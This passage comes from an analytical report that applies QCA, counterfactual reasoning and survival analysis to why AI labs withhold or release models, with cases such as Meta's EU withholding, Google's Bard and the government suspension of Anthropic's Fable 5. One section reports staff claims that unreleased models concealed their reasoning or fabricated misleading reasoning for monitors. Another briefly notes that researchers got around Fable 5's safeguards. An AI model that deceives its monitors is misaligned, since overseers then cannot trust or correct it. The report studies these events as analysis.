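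In the original coding, four rows consistently go with withholding: D R P, D r P, D r p and d r p. The first two differ only in whether a rival was available, so they reduce to D P, a reported danger together with another product to sell. The last two differ only in whether anybody had reported a danger, so they reduce to r p, no comparable rival and no other product. Writing a dot for "and" and a plus sign for "or", we get:

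D·P + r·p → withheld

The two routes account for five of the six cases of withholding. The exception is the July delay, and recoding it as above would leave no exceptions.

The first route makes sense because a developer with other products can still earn money while holding back a dangerous one. The second is harder to interpret, since having nothing to sell ought to push a company towards release. Its two cases, GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude in 2022, came from young organisations that still thought of themselves largely as research laboratories. That may explain the withholding better than the lack of products does, so the two cases don't establish that companies withhold models because they have nothing else to sell.

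We also have to decide what to do with the empty row, D R p. It describes a developer that has found a serious danger in its only product while a rival already sells something comparable. If we assume that this developer would withhold the model, the formula becomes simpler:

D + r·p → withheld

Now a reported danger seems to be enough for withholding under any circumstances. QCA researchers call this the parsimonious solution, because it uses any assumption about empty rows that makes the formula shorter. But a start-up in that position would have no other income and could reason that customers would get the same capability from its rival anyway, so it might well release the model. No case settles the matter, so the longer formula is safer. Rubinson and Ragin recommend reporting the parsimonious solution alongside at least one other, and generally prefer an intermediate solution that makes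 assumptions only about empty rows where the researcher has good grounds to expect a particular outcome.

We can analyse release separately. The two rows in which every case ended in release are d R p and d r P. They differ in two conditions, so we can't combine them.

### Degrees of membership

The table counts a ten-day delay and a cancellation as the same outcome. Fuzzy sets avoid this by allowing scores between 0 and 1. In Rubinson and Ragin's example of "elderly people", somebody under 60 might score 0, somebody over 79 might score 1, and those between would score somewhere in between.

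Suppose we score the degree of withholding as 1.0 for GPT-6.1 Astra, 0.8 for Mythos Preview, 0.7 for GPT-2 in February 2019 and 0.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If these four keep a score of 1 for a reported danger and the other six keep 0, the consistency is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/4, or about 0.68, down from 1.00 with crisp coding. The decisions are the same, and much of the drop comes from scoring Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten days of withholding as 0.2 instead of 1.

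The formula penalises large gaps more than small ones. In Ragin's example of 12 imaginary countries, one small gap lowers the consistency from 1.00 to 0.98, while one large gap lowers it to 0.86. The scores still depend on the researcher's judgement. One could reasonably give Mythos Preview 0.6, for example, since more than 40 organisations had access. Ragin wants researchers to publish their scoring rules so that others can repeat the work.

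### Coincidence analysis

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner's coincidence analysis uses similar data to QCA, but it builds combinations up from single conditions instead of removing conditions from complete rows. It adds conditions only when a single one isn't sufficient, then looks for the smallest set of these combinations that accounts for the outcome. It doesn't require the researcher to fill in empty rows.

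In the ten decisions, a reported danger is sufficient for withholding. Neither of the other two conditions is sufficient alone, because Anthropic released Fable 5 when it had no rival and OpenAI released GPT-2 in November when it had no other product. Those two conditions are sufficient together. Coincidence analysis therefore gives D + r·p (a reported danger, or no rival and no other product). QCA gives the same formula if we assume that the developer in the empty row would withhold its model. Applying the formula to a new company relies on that assumption, even if the formula came from coincidence analysis.

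The other main difference is that coincidence analysis can look for causal chains. Suppose a dangerous test result leads the government to issue an order, and the order makes the company withdraw the model. In QCA, the researcher chooses one outcome, here the withdrawal, and would normally list the test result and the order side by side as conditions. Coincidence analysis can treat the order as both an effect of the test result and a cause of the withdrawal. Cooper and Glaesser (2016) discuss the problems with this search when chance affects the outcomes, in *The set theoretic analysis of probabilistic regularities with fsQCA, QCApro and CNA*.

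### Too many rows for too few cases

Three conditions leave out most of the proposed explanations. Adding cost and legal pressure would make five conditions, which require 2⁵ = 32 rows. Ten cases can fill at most ten rows, so at least 22 would be empty. Including all seven candidate causes listed at the start of this report would require 128 rows, and at least 118 would be empty.

Rows with few cases also tend to look consistent by chance. A row with only one case is always consistent, and four of the seven filled rows in the table have only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra are in the same row and both ended in withholding, but that would happen a quarter of the time if each outcome were a coin toss.

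Ragin similarly warns that 17 cases out of 20 are more convincing than three out of three, even though the latter is perfectly consistent. If the true rate of withholding were 65%, a benchmark he uses, we would still see withholding in four out of four cases about 18% of the time.

In 2015 the political scientist Bear Braumoeller proposed a permutation test to measure this risk. The researcher shuffles the outcomes among the cases many times and counts how often chance produces a result as strong as the real one. For the ten decisions, we can calculate this frequency exactly. There are 210 ways to choose which four cases have a reported danger, and in 15 of them all four are among the six withheld models. So chance alone would give perfect consistency about 7% of the time.

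That would be the right figure only if we had planned to test that one condition. With three conditions, each of which can be present, absent or ignored, there are 26 combinations, so at least one is more likely to fit well by chance. Braumoeller adjusts his test for this. When he re-examined a study of protest movements in the Arab Spring, he found that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

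### Do the results hold up in simulations?

Nobody knows the true causes of real decisions, so we can't check whether QCA has found them. Several critics have therefore invented data with causes they chose themselves.

Lucas and Szatrowski (2014), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, ran simulations of this kind and reported that QCA failed to recover the right answer. In a line Rohlfing quotes, they called it "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions". Rohlfing also mentions a notorious mistake in their first simulation. *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014), a reply in the same journal issue, defended the method in principle, arguing that the critics had misunderstood parts of it and that it can reveal alternative routes to an outcome and distinguish necessary from sufficient causes.

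In 2015, Chris Krogslund, Donghyun Danny Choi and Mathias Poertner repeated three published studies that had used fuzzy sets, and found that small changes in the researchers' settings could change which conditions appeared sufficient. When they added randomly generated variables to the data, QCA was highly likely to include them in its solutions. If we added an irrelevant condition to the ten decisions, such as whether the announcement fell on a Tuesday, it could easily appear in the solution.

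In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Hug accepts the method for testing exact hypotheses that allow no exceptions, using error-free measurements, but thinks few fields can meet those conditions. The study of release decisions falls far short of them. For example, we can't even be sure whether OpenAI had found a danger in July 2025.

Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem defended QCA in 2017, arguing that some of these simulations were unfair because the critics had marked it wrong whenever it failed to recover the full explanation. If companies withhold models either when they find a danger and have other products, or when a court orders it, a solution that includes only the first route is incomplete but not false. They also argued that when several formulas fit the same data, QCA should offer all of them.

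In *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Arel-Bundock (2022) took both objections into account. He generated data sets of 20 to 300 cases from a known rule with four conditions, added up to three miscoded cases, and measured what share of the claims supported by each solution was false. When QCA offered several solutions, he graded only the best one.

With 300 cases and a consistency threshold of 1.00, about 38% of the claims were false when one case was miscoded, and more than 70% were false when three were. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 helped in large data sets, but with 20 correct cases and one miscoded case, about 30% of the claims were still false. Finding the complete rule usually took more than 70 cases, and more than 300 when some combinations were more common than others, as they are in real life.

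Arel-Bundock describes a double bind in which small data sets contain too few combinations of conditions and large ones are likely to contain mistakes. Half of the 199 published QCA studies he surveyed had fewer than 63 cases.

Arel-Bundock concludes that detailed knowledge of the cases is essential because it helps researchers avoid coding errors and question solutions that make no sense. Rubinson and Ragin would agree, and add that nobody should run QCA mechanically. This is a reasonable defence of careful use of the method, but it means that much of the explanation of a decision has to come from the case studies. The table above has ten cases, half as many as Arel-Bundock's smallest data sets, and at least two of its codes are disputed.

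## What can comparisons across countries, dates and later decisions show?

The ten decisions in the truth table involved different companies, models and years, so many things besides the three coded conditions could explain why some models were released and others weren't. Comparing more similar cases removes most of these differences. If a company offers a model in London but withholds the same model in Paris on the same day, neither the model's abilities nor the company's finances can explain the difference. John Stuart Mill called this the method of difference in *A System of Logic* (1843). If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and the outcome occurs in only one of them, then that circumstance is a cause of the outcome, part of a cause, or an effect of it.

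No two real decisions differ in only one way. To attribute a difference in outcome to one factor, we have to assume that no other relevant factor differs and that the company's choice in one case didn't influence its choice in the other. When we compare dates instead of places, we also have to assume that the company would have carried on as before without the suspected cause.

### The same model in two places

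In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama model from customers in the European Union. The model could work with images, audio and video as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). It still planned to launch the model in the United Kingdom and to offer a new text-only Llama in the EU.

| Model | European Union | United Kingdom |
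|---|---|---|
| Text-only Llama | Offered | Offered |
| Multimodal Llama | Withheld | Offered |

With two models and two places, we can use a method called difference-in-differences. If we score withholding as 1 and offering as 0, the gap between the EU and the UK is 1 − 0 = 1 for the multimodal model and 0 − 0 = 0 for the text-only one, so the difference between the gaps is 1. This subtraction removes anything that affected all of Meta's models in the EU equally, such as a general dislike of doing business there, and anything that affected the multimodal model equally everywhere, such as the danger of misuse. The cause of the withholding therefore had to be specific to multimodal models in the EU.

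Meta's explanation passes this test. Its problem was how to train models on European users' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not the AI Act, which the EU was still finalising. Meta had announced in May that it would train on public Facebook and Instagram posts. In June regulators ordered it to pause, and a couple of weeks later it received dozens of questions from across the region. The UK has a nearly identical law, so the wording of the GDPR can't explain why Meta treated the UK and the EU differently. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer to interpret existing law than regulators elsewhere. But the British regulator had also asked Meta to pause training that June, so the pause alone doesn't explain the difference either.

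The explanation is also incomplete, because a rule against training on Europeans' posts doesn't stop a company from training on other data and offering the result in Europe. Meta said that it needed European data for its products to reflect the region's terminology and culture. Without that data the product would probably be worse, but Meta's reason doesn't make it illegal to offer. Meta may have been bargaining, since European businesses that lost access to a free model might press the regulators to give way.

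The comparison can't separate legal uncertainty from bargaining, because both were present in the EU and both were weaker or absent in the UK. Internal records could help separate them. If Meta's lawyers feared a fine for offering the model, the records should include their advice about that risk. If Meta was bargaining, they should include staff discussions of what concession would bring the model back. Later releases could help too. Meta's licence for Llama 4 also excluded people and companies based in the EU, but the model came out in April 2025, a month before the Irish regulator cleared the way for Meta to train on Europeans' posts. An open multimodal model released after May 2025 would be a better test, since the legal uncertainty about training should have shrunk by then.

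*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the British Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes a much larger comparison. It covers 375 language models that companies released between June 2018 and May 2026, and the Croatian news site tportal reports its main figures in *Zašto Europa kaska za SAD-om?*. Compared with the United States, at least 11% of the releases came late or not at all in the EU, and 7% in the UK. The paper counts 68 delays and non-releases and attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to nearly 68, the total probably counts some models twice, once for each place, so the 56 are probably not all separate decisions.

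Delays in the UK suggest that something it shares with the EU, perhaps data protection law, slows releases. The extra delays in the EU need another explanation, because the two have nearly the same data protection rules. The Euronews headline *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) mentions only the rules, but the researchers attribute the difference to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules apply to language models. That is plausible, though the EU also has more official languages and a separate law on digital markets, which could also delay releases.

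The companies also differ. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, more than twice the overall rate in each. The law alone doesn't easily explain why Meta's rate was so high. Meta may have had more multimodal models, which the researchers found faced greater obstacles than text models, or more user data that could be disputed, or it may have been more willing to enter a dispute.

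By 2026 the pattern had changed. GovAI found no publicly released model that a developer delayed or withheld in the EU or UK between January and May. It suggests two explanations: companies had become more commercial, with established compliance teams, and regulators had clarified the rules. Both changes happened over the same years, so we can't separate their effects from the trend alone. If a new laboratory with no compliance team also released its models in Europe on time, clearer rules would be the better explanation.

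During those five months, companies restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind to selected users. European regulation is a poor explanation for these restrictions, because most Americans couldn't use the models either.

### ChatGPT and Google's change of course

Google first showed its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 and published a paper about it in January 2022, but didn't make the model generally available. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" for holding back the language models she knew about, and gave LaMDA as an example. She admitted this could sound like public relations, but she thought everyone in her management chain was genuinely worried about the models falling into the wrong hands.

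OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over it. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and on 21 March it began admitting users in the United States and the UK. The company and the family of models were the same as a year earlier. The main change was the competition, and the timing of Bard is hard to explain without it.

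Google's release of a model after a rival's success doesn't show that its earlier ethical concerns were insincere, as some people conclude. A company withholds a model if B + V > C, where B is what it expects to gain by waiting, V is the value it puts on avoiding harm, and C is what it expects to lose by waiting. For Google, B could include protecting its reputation and its search advertising. Suppose that one company has V = 5 and B = 1, while another has V = 0 and B = 6. If a rival's success raises C from 2 to 10, both companies withhold the model beforehand and release it afterwards, so outsiders can't tell from these decisions that only the first was sincere about avoiding harm.

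ChatGPT may have changed V and B as well. Once a similar chatbot was available to everyone, Bard could do less additional harm, so a sincere company had reason to lower V. The public had also proved fairly tolerant of a chatbot that made things up, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation. We can therefore infer from the sequence of events that ChatGPT probably affected the release date, but not which of these changes was responsible.

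To learn about sincerity, we need evidence that depends on V. Turc also said that Google was very sceptical about using generative models even in its own internal products. An internal tool wouldn't embarrass the company in public or take customers from its search engine, so this scepticism counts against the idea that reputation and advertising were the only reasons for Google's caution. But Google might have avoided such tools because the models weren't good enough.

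Cottier published Turc's account in December 2022, before Google announced Bard, so Turc couldn't have adjusted it to explain the reversal. She had also left Google, though she may still have felt loyal to it. A bigger weakness is that the managers whose feelings she could describe may not have been the people who decided about LaMDA.

In January 2023 the New York Times described a Google presentation in which the company planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. This is consistent with Google having sincere concerns about harm that competition outweighed, but "risk" could also mean risk to Google. Knowing which reviews Google shortened for Bard would help distinguish these explanations. If it kept the checks for harm to users and dropped the ones that protected its brand, the case for sincere concern would be much stronger.

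### The government order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and suspended it, along with Mythos 5, that Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

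This before-and-after comparison is about as strong as they get, because little else about Anthropic can have changed in under five hours. Its less capable models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so a general shortage of processors doesn't explain the suspension. The government lifted the controls, the suspected cause, on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported problem in over 99% of cases. Waiting for that classifier is a less likely reason for the suspension, because Anthropic had sold Fable 5 without it until the letter arrived.

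The order covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, but not Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that Anthropic argued the order's scope left it no choice but to disable the models for everyone. This is convincing for Fable 5, because Anthropic had no way to check nationality and said the model had reached hundreds of millions of people. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted partners could use. Anthropic could hardly have sorted those partners' staff by nationality on a Friday evening, but it might have done so within days, if the order allowed that.

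Anthropic had already faced another decision that day, whether to withdraw Fable 5. Amazon's researchers had found a way around some of the model's safeguards, and Amazon told the administration on Thursday night. An official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often clashed with Anthropic, said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different account from a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down and had not previously told it of any national security threat.

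In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to take the model down before issuing an order, and Anthropic left it up. The accounts differ on how much time and information the company had, so it is unclear whether Amodei rejected a specific warning or a demand he couldn't assess. Records of the calls could settle this. The evidence so far best supports the view that Anthropic declined to withdraw the models voluntarily, the government then barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic complied by suspending them for everyone.

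### Why did the government act?

The order's timing makes it a good explanation of the suspension, but doesn't show why the government issued it. Some observers saw the order as punishment. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Sacks denied that the order was connected to this dispute. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a senior official's view that Anthropic hadn't taken the government's request seriously enough. Several sources also said the government had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test case for a new executive order on AI, so officials may have wanted to set a precedent as well as contain a danger.

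Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI provides weak evidence that officials weren't only trying to punish Anthropic. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Officials would have had no reason to ask this of Anthropic's main competitor if punishing Anthropic had been their only aim. They did treat the companies differently, giving Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request, but OpenAI complied.

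The order in which access returned suggests that officials cared a great deal about who was using the model. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted in Fortune (2026). Fable 5 was still suspended, although it was the version with more safeguards. This counts against the view that officials simply wanted to hurt the company.

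Anthropic's account, however, suggests that the order kept very little out of circulation. Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. It also said that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it. It is less clear what officials believed on 12 June. Anthropic had told them that other models could do the same, but the officials had known of the problem for only a day.

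OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.6 can't serve as an independent case, because the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best product. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios. A government request made after that shutdown put more pressure on OpenAI than the same request would have a month earlier.

The episode also complicates comparisons between Anthropic's decisions before and after it. Lutnick said that Anthropic agreed, as part of the settlement, to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for future models. He also wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anyone explaining Anthropic's release decisions from July onwards, including the November pause, has to check whether officials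 had a part in them.

### Estimating the time to release

With enough decisions, we could use statistics to estimate how much each factor prolongs the wait for a model. Event-history analysis, which medical researchers call survival analysis, deals with the time until something happens. Let T be the time from when a model is ready until its general release. The hazard at time t is

h(t) = lim P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt approaches 0

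This is the rate at which models come out at time t, among those that companies are still holding back. The statistician David Cox proposed in 1972 that the hazard could depend on a set of conditions x₁ to xₖ as follows:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard for a model with none of the conditions, and each coefficient β measures the effect of one condition. If x₁ is 1 when testers have reported a danger and exp(β₁) is 0.5, a reported danger halves the hazard at every moment. For example, if 10% of the models still waiting would otherwise be released each week, a reported danger reduces that to 5%, and the time until half of them are released rises from about six and a half weeks to about thirteen and a half.

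This approach has two advantages over a truth table. It can record conditions that change during the wait, such as Google having no rival chatbot until ChatGPT appeared. It can also include models still unreleased when the study ends, by counting them as having waited at least until then. A cancelled model such as GPT-6.1 Astra needs separate treatment because it is no longer waiting for release. We also have to decide when to start counting, since the wait for Mythos was 105 days from staff access but 63 from the announcement.

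The main difficulty is the number of cases. There are perhaps ten well-documented withholdings, and some of them never ended in release. What matters for the precision of a coefficient is the number of releases, not the number of days. If D models come out and a share p of them had the condition, the standard error of β is roughly

1 / √(D × p × (1 − p))

Suppose all ten models were released and half of them had a reported danger. The standard error of the log hazard ratio would be 1/√2.5, or about 0.63. If we estimated that a reported danger halved the hazard of release, the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio would run from about 0.14 to 1.7. The data would therefore be compatible with a reported danger cutting the rate of release to about a seventh or raising it by about 70%.

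That calculation includes only one coefficient. By the same approximation, we would need about 65 releases to have an 80% chance of detecting a factor that halves the hazard. The conditions also tend to occur together, since the most capable models are the most likely to cause alarm, cost a lot to run and have no rival. If danger and cost had a correlation of 0.8, we would need about 180 releases to separate their effects. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events per coefficient, so the seven candidate causes would require 70 releases even by that looser standard. Software may still produce seven coefficients from ten cases, but they would be worthless.

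GovAI's sample of 375 models is a much better size for this, and since most of the models came out in several places, the same model's releases can be compared across regions. For instance, the general danger of Claude 3 Opus can't explain why Europeans waited 71 days for its web version. But the sample includes only models that were released somewhere, so it can help explain regional delays but not why a company would withhold a model from the whole world.

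### Safety frameworks as predictions

We can also test explanations by using them to predict decisions that companies haven't made yet. Safety frameworks already contain such predictions, because companies publish them before they know which cases will arise. The more outcomes a framework forbids, the more we learn from whether the company keeps to it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A High model must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model must also have such safeguards during development, and OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. A model would be Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

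On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

The framework allowed OpenAI to release a "Critical" model if it had sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI decides for itself what is sufficient, so the rating did not mean that the model would stay inside the company. The restrictions on cybersecurity and the pause of some internal work in August are what the framework would lead us to expect. The speed of the release is more surprising, because OpenAI needed a standard for Critical models before it could proceed. The framework probably shaped the decision if OpenAI wrote that standard before it knew what GPT-6 Astra could do. But if OpenAI wrote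 it in August, with the launch already planned, it may have fitted the standard to the model. Any revision of the framework between April 2025 and September 2026 would matter for the same reason.

OpenAI's decision about the next model was even harder to predict from the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached the highest danger level, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, citing faults in its behavior. The framework mostly concerns a model's capabilities, so a forecaster who knew only the capability levels would have had no reason to expect this difference.

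Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became less useful for predicting the company's decisions in February 2026. The policy had previously committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, so going ahead without them would have been a clear breach. Under the third version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, so it could pause or go ahead depending on how large it thinks its lead is. This may well describe what the company would do more realistically, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic has departed from the policy. A pause is now better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted at the time than of what the policy required.

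Predictions by outsiders can be just as hard to test. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* said that if OpenAI's next major model, codenamed Spud, proved as good at hacking as Mythos, OpenAI's decision about releasing it would show whether Anthropic's restraint had become a norm or remained an exception. By June, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 public and restricted GPT-5.5 Cyber to selected users. This could count as either following Anthropic's example or ignoring it. A better prediction would have specified how long a restriction had to last, and for which users, to count as a norm.

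The same article reports a more precise forecast by Anthropic itself, which planned to introduce its new safeguards with an Opus model that posed less risk and to offer models like Mythos widely only after that. New Opus models did come out before Fable 5, but this is modest evidence because a company can usually make its own forecasts come true. Anthropic also said that in the month before the launch of Fable 5, it moved enough staff to double the number of people working on safeguards. This is stronger evidence, because Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it had only been waiting for processors.

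### Testing the explanations on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most advanced internal models (summarised in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release*, 2026). Researchers said some models concealed their reasoning, or invented a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios had more than two dozen sources, and the debate included whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to keep training new ones. Another option, mentioned in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, was to offer the models' abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical products.

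All these articles repeat one report, which doesn't name the employees. It shows that some staff were worried, but not that their worries decided anything. The report is useful mainly because the models are still unreleased, so we can say now what each explanation predicts.

| If the main cause is | We should expect |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Release soon after safeguards improve, with dangerous subjects blocked or limited to vetted users |
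| Unreliable behaviour | Limits on the company's own use as well, and no release until researchers can control or monitor the models better |
| Cost and capacity | Release as new processors arrive, with high prices or tight usage limits on harmless subjects too |
| Competition | Heavy internal use, and release soon after a rival offers something similar |
| Law and government | Dates that follow official orders or approvals, and differences between countries |
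| Product quality | Replacement by a better model, with little interest in using the old one internally |
| Publicity | Prominent announcements of restraint, followed by release once they have had their effect |

A company's internal use of a model is the best way to tell whether it is withholding the model because of unreliable behaviour or because of competition. A company that fears it can't control a model should be reluctant to give it access to its own systems, while one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals should use the model as much as it can. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If Anthropic acts on that view, its staff should also be using the unreleased models less, or under tighter controls. Outsiders can't see this directly, but future system cards may describe how staff used a model before its release, as the one for Mythos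 did.

The publicity explanation is the hardest to test because it gives no date by which the announcements should have had their effect. Anthropic's share price doesn't help much. It fell below the initial offering price on the day of the Axios report, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, and rose six days later, when Amodei announced the pause. A company worried about its shares might have announced a pause to reassure investors, but it could as easily have announced a new product.

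Amodei attributed the pause to misuse classifiers, whereas the employees in the Axios report were worried about models that deceive their monitors. A better classifier can block a customer's request for help with a cyberattack but does little about a model that hides its reasoning. If misuse is the obstacle, we would expect Anthropic to release the models within weeks of announcing that the classifiers meet its standard. If it still withholds them after that announcement, we should look harder at the other explanations, starting with control and capacity.

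## Can anyone know what the laboratory would otherwise have done?

Saying that a dangerous test result caused a company to withhold a model implies that the company would have released it without that result. Nobody can check this counterfactual directly, because even complete internal records cover only the situation the company actually faced. Comparisons with other companies, countries or dates substitute a real decision for the hypothetical one, but the circumstances of that decision always differ in more than the test result.

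Political scientists have the same problem with wars and revolutions. Somebody who blames the First World War on generals who believed in striking first is claiming that more cautious generals would have kept the peace. Fearon (1991) explains in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that a researcher with one case and many possible causes can look for real cases in which the suspected cause was absent, or can imagine the same case without it. Researchers who write case studies routinely do the second, often without saying so. Fearon wanted them to state the imagined case openly and defend it, since readers can't criticise an unstated claim.

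People in charge use counterfactuals too. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters that other choices would have brought. Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably lost much of its lead by delaying Mythos is also a counterfactual, because it depends on how far ahead Anthropic would have been if it had released Mythos earlier.

Richard Ned Lebow argued in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000) that counterfactual arguments differ from factual ones only in degree, since both depend on their assumptions, on the logic that links cause to outcome, and on how well they fit the evidence. This seems right for explanations of release decisions, so counterfactual claims about them should not all be dismissed as speculation. It is no easier to prove that a danger caused a delay than to prove that there would have been no delay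 without the danger, although the first claim sounds more factual.

### Standards for a good counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six standards for a good counterfactual. It should specify what changes and what follows, and its assumptions should be compatible with one another and with the change. It should also alter as little of real history as possible, fit established theory and known statistical patterns, and imply something we can test elsewhere. Levy groups similar advice under three questions: whether the claim is clear, whether the change could have happened, and whether the supposed result would then have followed. James Mahoney and Rodrigo Barrenechea, who also defend small changes to history, conclude that counterfactual analysis is best suited to claims about necessary conditions. Lebow thought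 many of the proposed standards were unrealistic and too strict, and offered eight of his own.

One counterfactual claim is that OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 if the model had matched its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the two tests where it did worse. The claim is clear, and the change it requires is small, because GPT-6 Astra had already reached those scores. It fits the known facts, since OpenAI had planned an October release. It also includes a mechanism, in which safety staff compare a model's results with their standard and clear it for launch if it passes. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra a month earlier is a similar real case.

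The claim still has two weak points. First, persistence trades off against staying within scope, so a version with better scores might have given up more easily, and OpenAI might have rejected it as a poor product. Second, the concern that led OpenAI to pause training the week before might have stopped the launch whatever the scores. OpenAI's launch plans could resolve both doubts.

The claim that Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April if it had cared only about profit requires changing far too much. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic largely because of their views on safety. With different motives, they might have stayed at OpenAI, and Mythos might never have existed. The claim also doesn't explain how caring only about profit would have led to the release, since a company with that motive could have withheld a model that cost too much to serve. A better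 counterfactual is that Anthropic would have released the model with its classifiers in April if the safeguards team had reported in March that they were ready. This changes only the team's report.

### The probability of necessity

A good counterfactual argument still ends with a word such as "probably". With records of many decisions, we could put limits on that probability. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a factor, given that both did occur. Let X = 1 mean that testers reported a serious risk and Y = 1 mean that the company withheld the model. If Y₀ is what the company would have done without the report, then

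PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Statisticians often call the same quantity the probability of causation, as Dawid and Musio note in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014).

Suppose companies withhold 60% of models with a serious risk finding and 20% of models without one. Suppose also that the finding is unconfounded, meaning that companies would have withheld both groups at the same rate if neither had had findings. Then if we could erase the findings from 100 models that had them, companies would withhold 20 of those models instead of 60, but we don't know which 20. The table shows the two most extreme possibilities.

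| What the company would do | Models, if findings matter least | Models, if findings matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold only if there is a finding | 40 | 60 |
| Withhold either way | 20 | 0 |
| Release either way | 40 | 20 |
| Withhold only if there is no finding | 0 | 20 |

Both columns produce the same records, with 60 models withheld when there are findings and 20 when there are none. In the first column, 40 of the 60 models withheld with findings would have been released without them, so the probability of necessity is 0.67. In the second, all 60 would have been released, so the probability is 1. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range between 0.67 and 1.

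Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general formula. If p₁ is the share of models that companies withhold after a finding and p₀ is the share they withhold without one, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

They also prove that nobody can improve these bounds without further assumptions or evidence. American courts have often held a product responsible for an illness if exposure more than doubles the risk. The formula supports this rule when there is no confounding, because the lower bound is then above one half.

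If companies withhold 60% of models after a finding and 50% without one, the probability that the finding made the difference when a model was withheld after one is between 0.10/0.60 and 0.50/0.60, or 0.17 and 0.83. The records would then be consistent with both a critic's claim that the finding probably made no difference and a company spokesperson's claim that it probably did.

### Could a danger lead to a release?

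Tian and Pearl use the term monotonicity for the assumption that a risk finding never causes a company to release a model it would otherwise have withheld. This assumption rules out the last row of the table, so the probability of necessity equals its lower bound, which is 0.67 in the first example and 0.17 in the second.

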